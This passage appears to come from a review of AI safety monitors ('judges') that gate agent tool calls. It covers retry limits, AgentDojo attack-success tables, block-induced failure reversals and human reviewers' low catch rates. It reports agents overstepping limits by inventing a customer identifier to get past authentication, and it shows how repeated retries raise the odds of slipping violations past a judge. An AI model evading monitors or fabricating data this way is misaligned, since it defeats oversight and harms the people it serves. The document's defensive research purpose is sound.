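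Commercial agents are meant to try again after a judge blocks an action. Claude Code returns each denial with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, it hands over to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that the programming agent Codex must likewise find "a materially safer path" or ask the user. False blocks do much less harm when the agent can retry, but a persistent agent also gets more chances to get a violation past the judge. If a judge misses 17% of violations, independently each time, an agent that attempts three violations will get at least one through 43% of the time.

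Ray measured the effect of blocking by running a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, through 949 AgentDojo episodes in each of three conditions. Every episode contained an attack. In two of the conditions, a gate scored each tool call with a judge and dropped risky ones.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
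| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate clearly reduced successful attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The lighter gate's effect could be due to chance (*p* = .09). On the office tasks, which made up 560 of the episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in the test on fixed items, did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of three thresholds. On banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls and lowered successful attacks only from 12 to 9 of 144.

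Ray then repeated 389 of the episodes and compared each one's outcome with and without a gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one action can send the agent into a different failure. Some of these reversals may be noise, because the agent's behavior varied between runs. Without a gate, it fell for 45 attacks on these tasks in the original run and 38 in the repeat. A comparison of two unguarded runs would have shown how many reversals to expect without any gate.

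Blocking can also leave an agent unable to finish safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on customer service tasks, with the same model acting as both agent and judge. The judge intervened against non-compliant actions in up to 94% of episodes, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, the agent completed the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. A common violation was inventing a customer's identifier to get past authentication.

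These results look much worse than those for exact gates in Case 1, where task success rose with enforcement. But the agents were weaker, and the system wasn't a strict gate because it accepted the last proposal after three failed attempts. Dantas and colleagues, whose review covers this finding, note that it comes from a single study and needs replication.

The gate's response to an objection also matters. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor for household robots that estimates the probability of a future violation. When the monitor prompted the agent again, unsafe behaviour fell by 65% and the agent kept 80% of its task completion. A stricter setting that halted the agent cut unsafe behaviour by 94% but reduced task completion further.

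### Giving the judge less to decide

Checking an email's recipient needs no judgement, so code can do it first and consult the judge only if the address is not on the approved list. If 90% of compliant emails go to approved recipients, a judge with a 3% false-block rate then blocks about 0.3% of all compliant emails. The judge misses no more violations than before, because every violation involves an unapproved recipient and still reaches it.

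The same approach works for a whole stack, because gates written in ordinary code, like those of Hong and colleagues, don't add to the judges' error rates. If code can check seven of the ten teams' constraints, the remaining three judges wrongly block at most 9% of compliant emails instead of 30%.

A judge's input can matter as much as how often it is consulted. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), Llama Guard raised false alarms 2.7% of the time when it checked what a robot perceived and 18.4% when it checked the robot's detailed plan, perhaps because isolated action verbs look dangerous. The robots' task completion closely followed the false-alarm rate.

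Sending every doubtful email to a person may not be an improvement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the judge in Anthropic's own product blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so a human reviewer is likely to be more useful if the other gates leave few emails to review.
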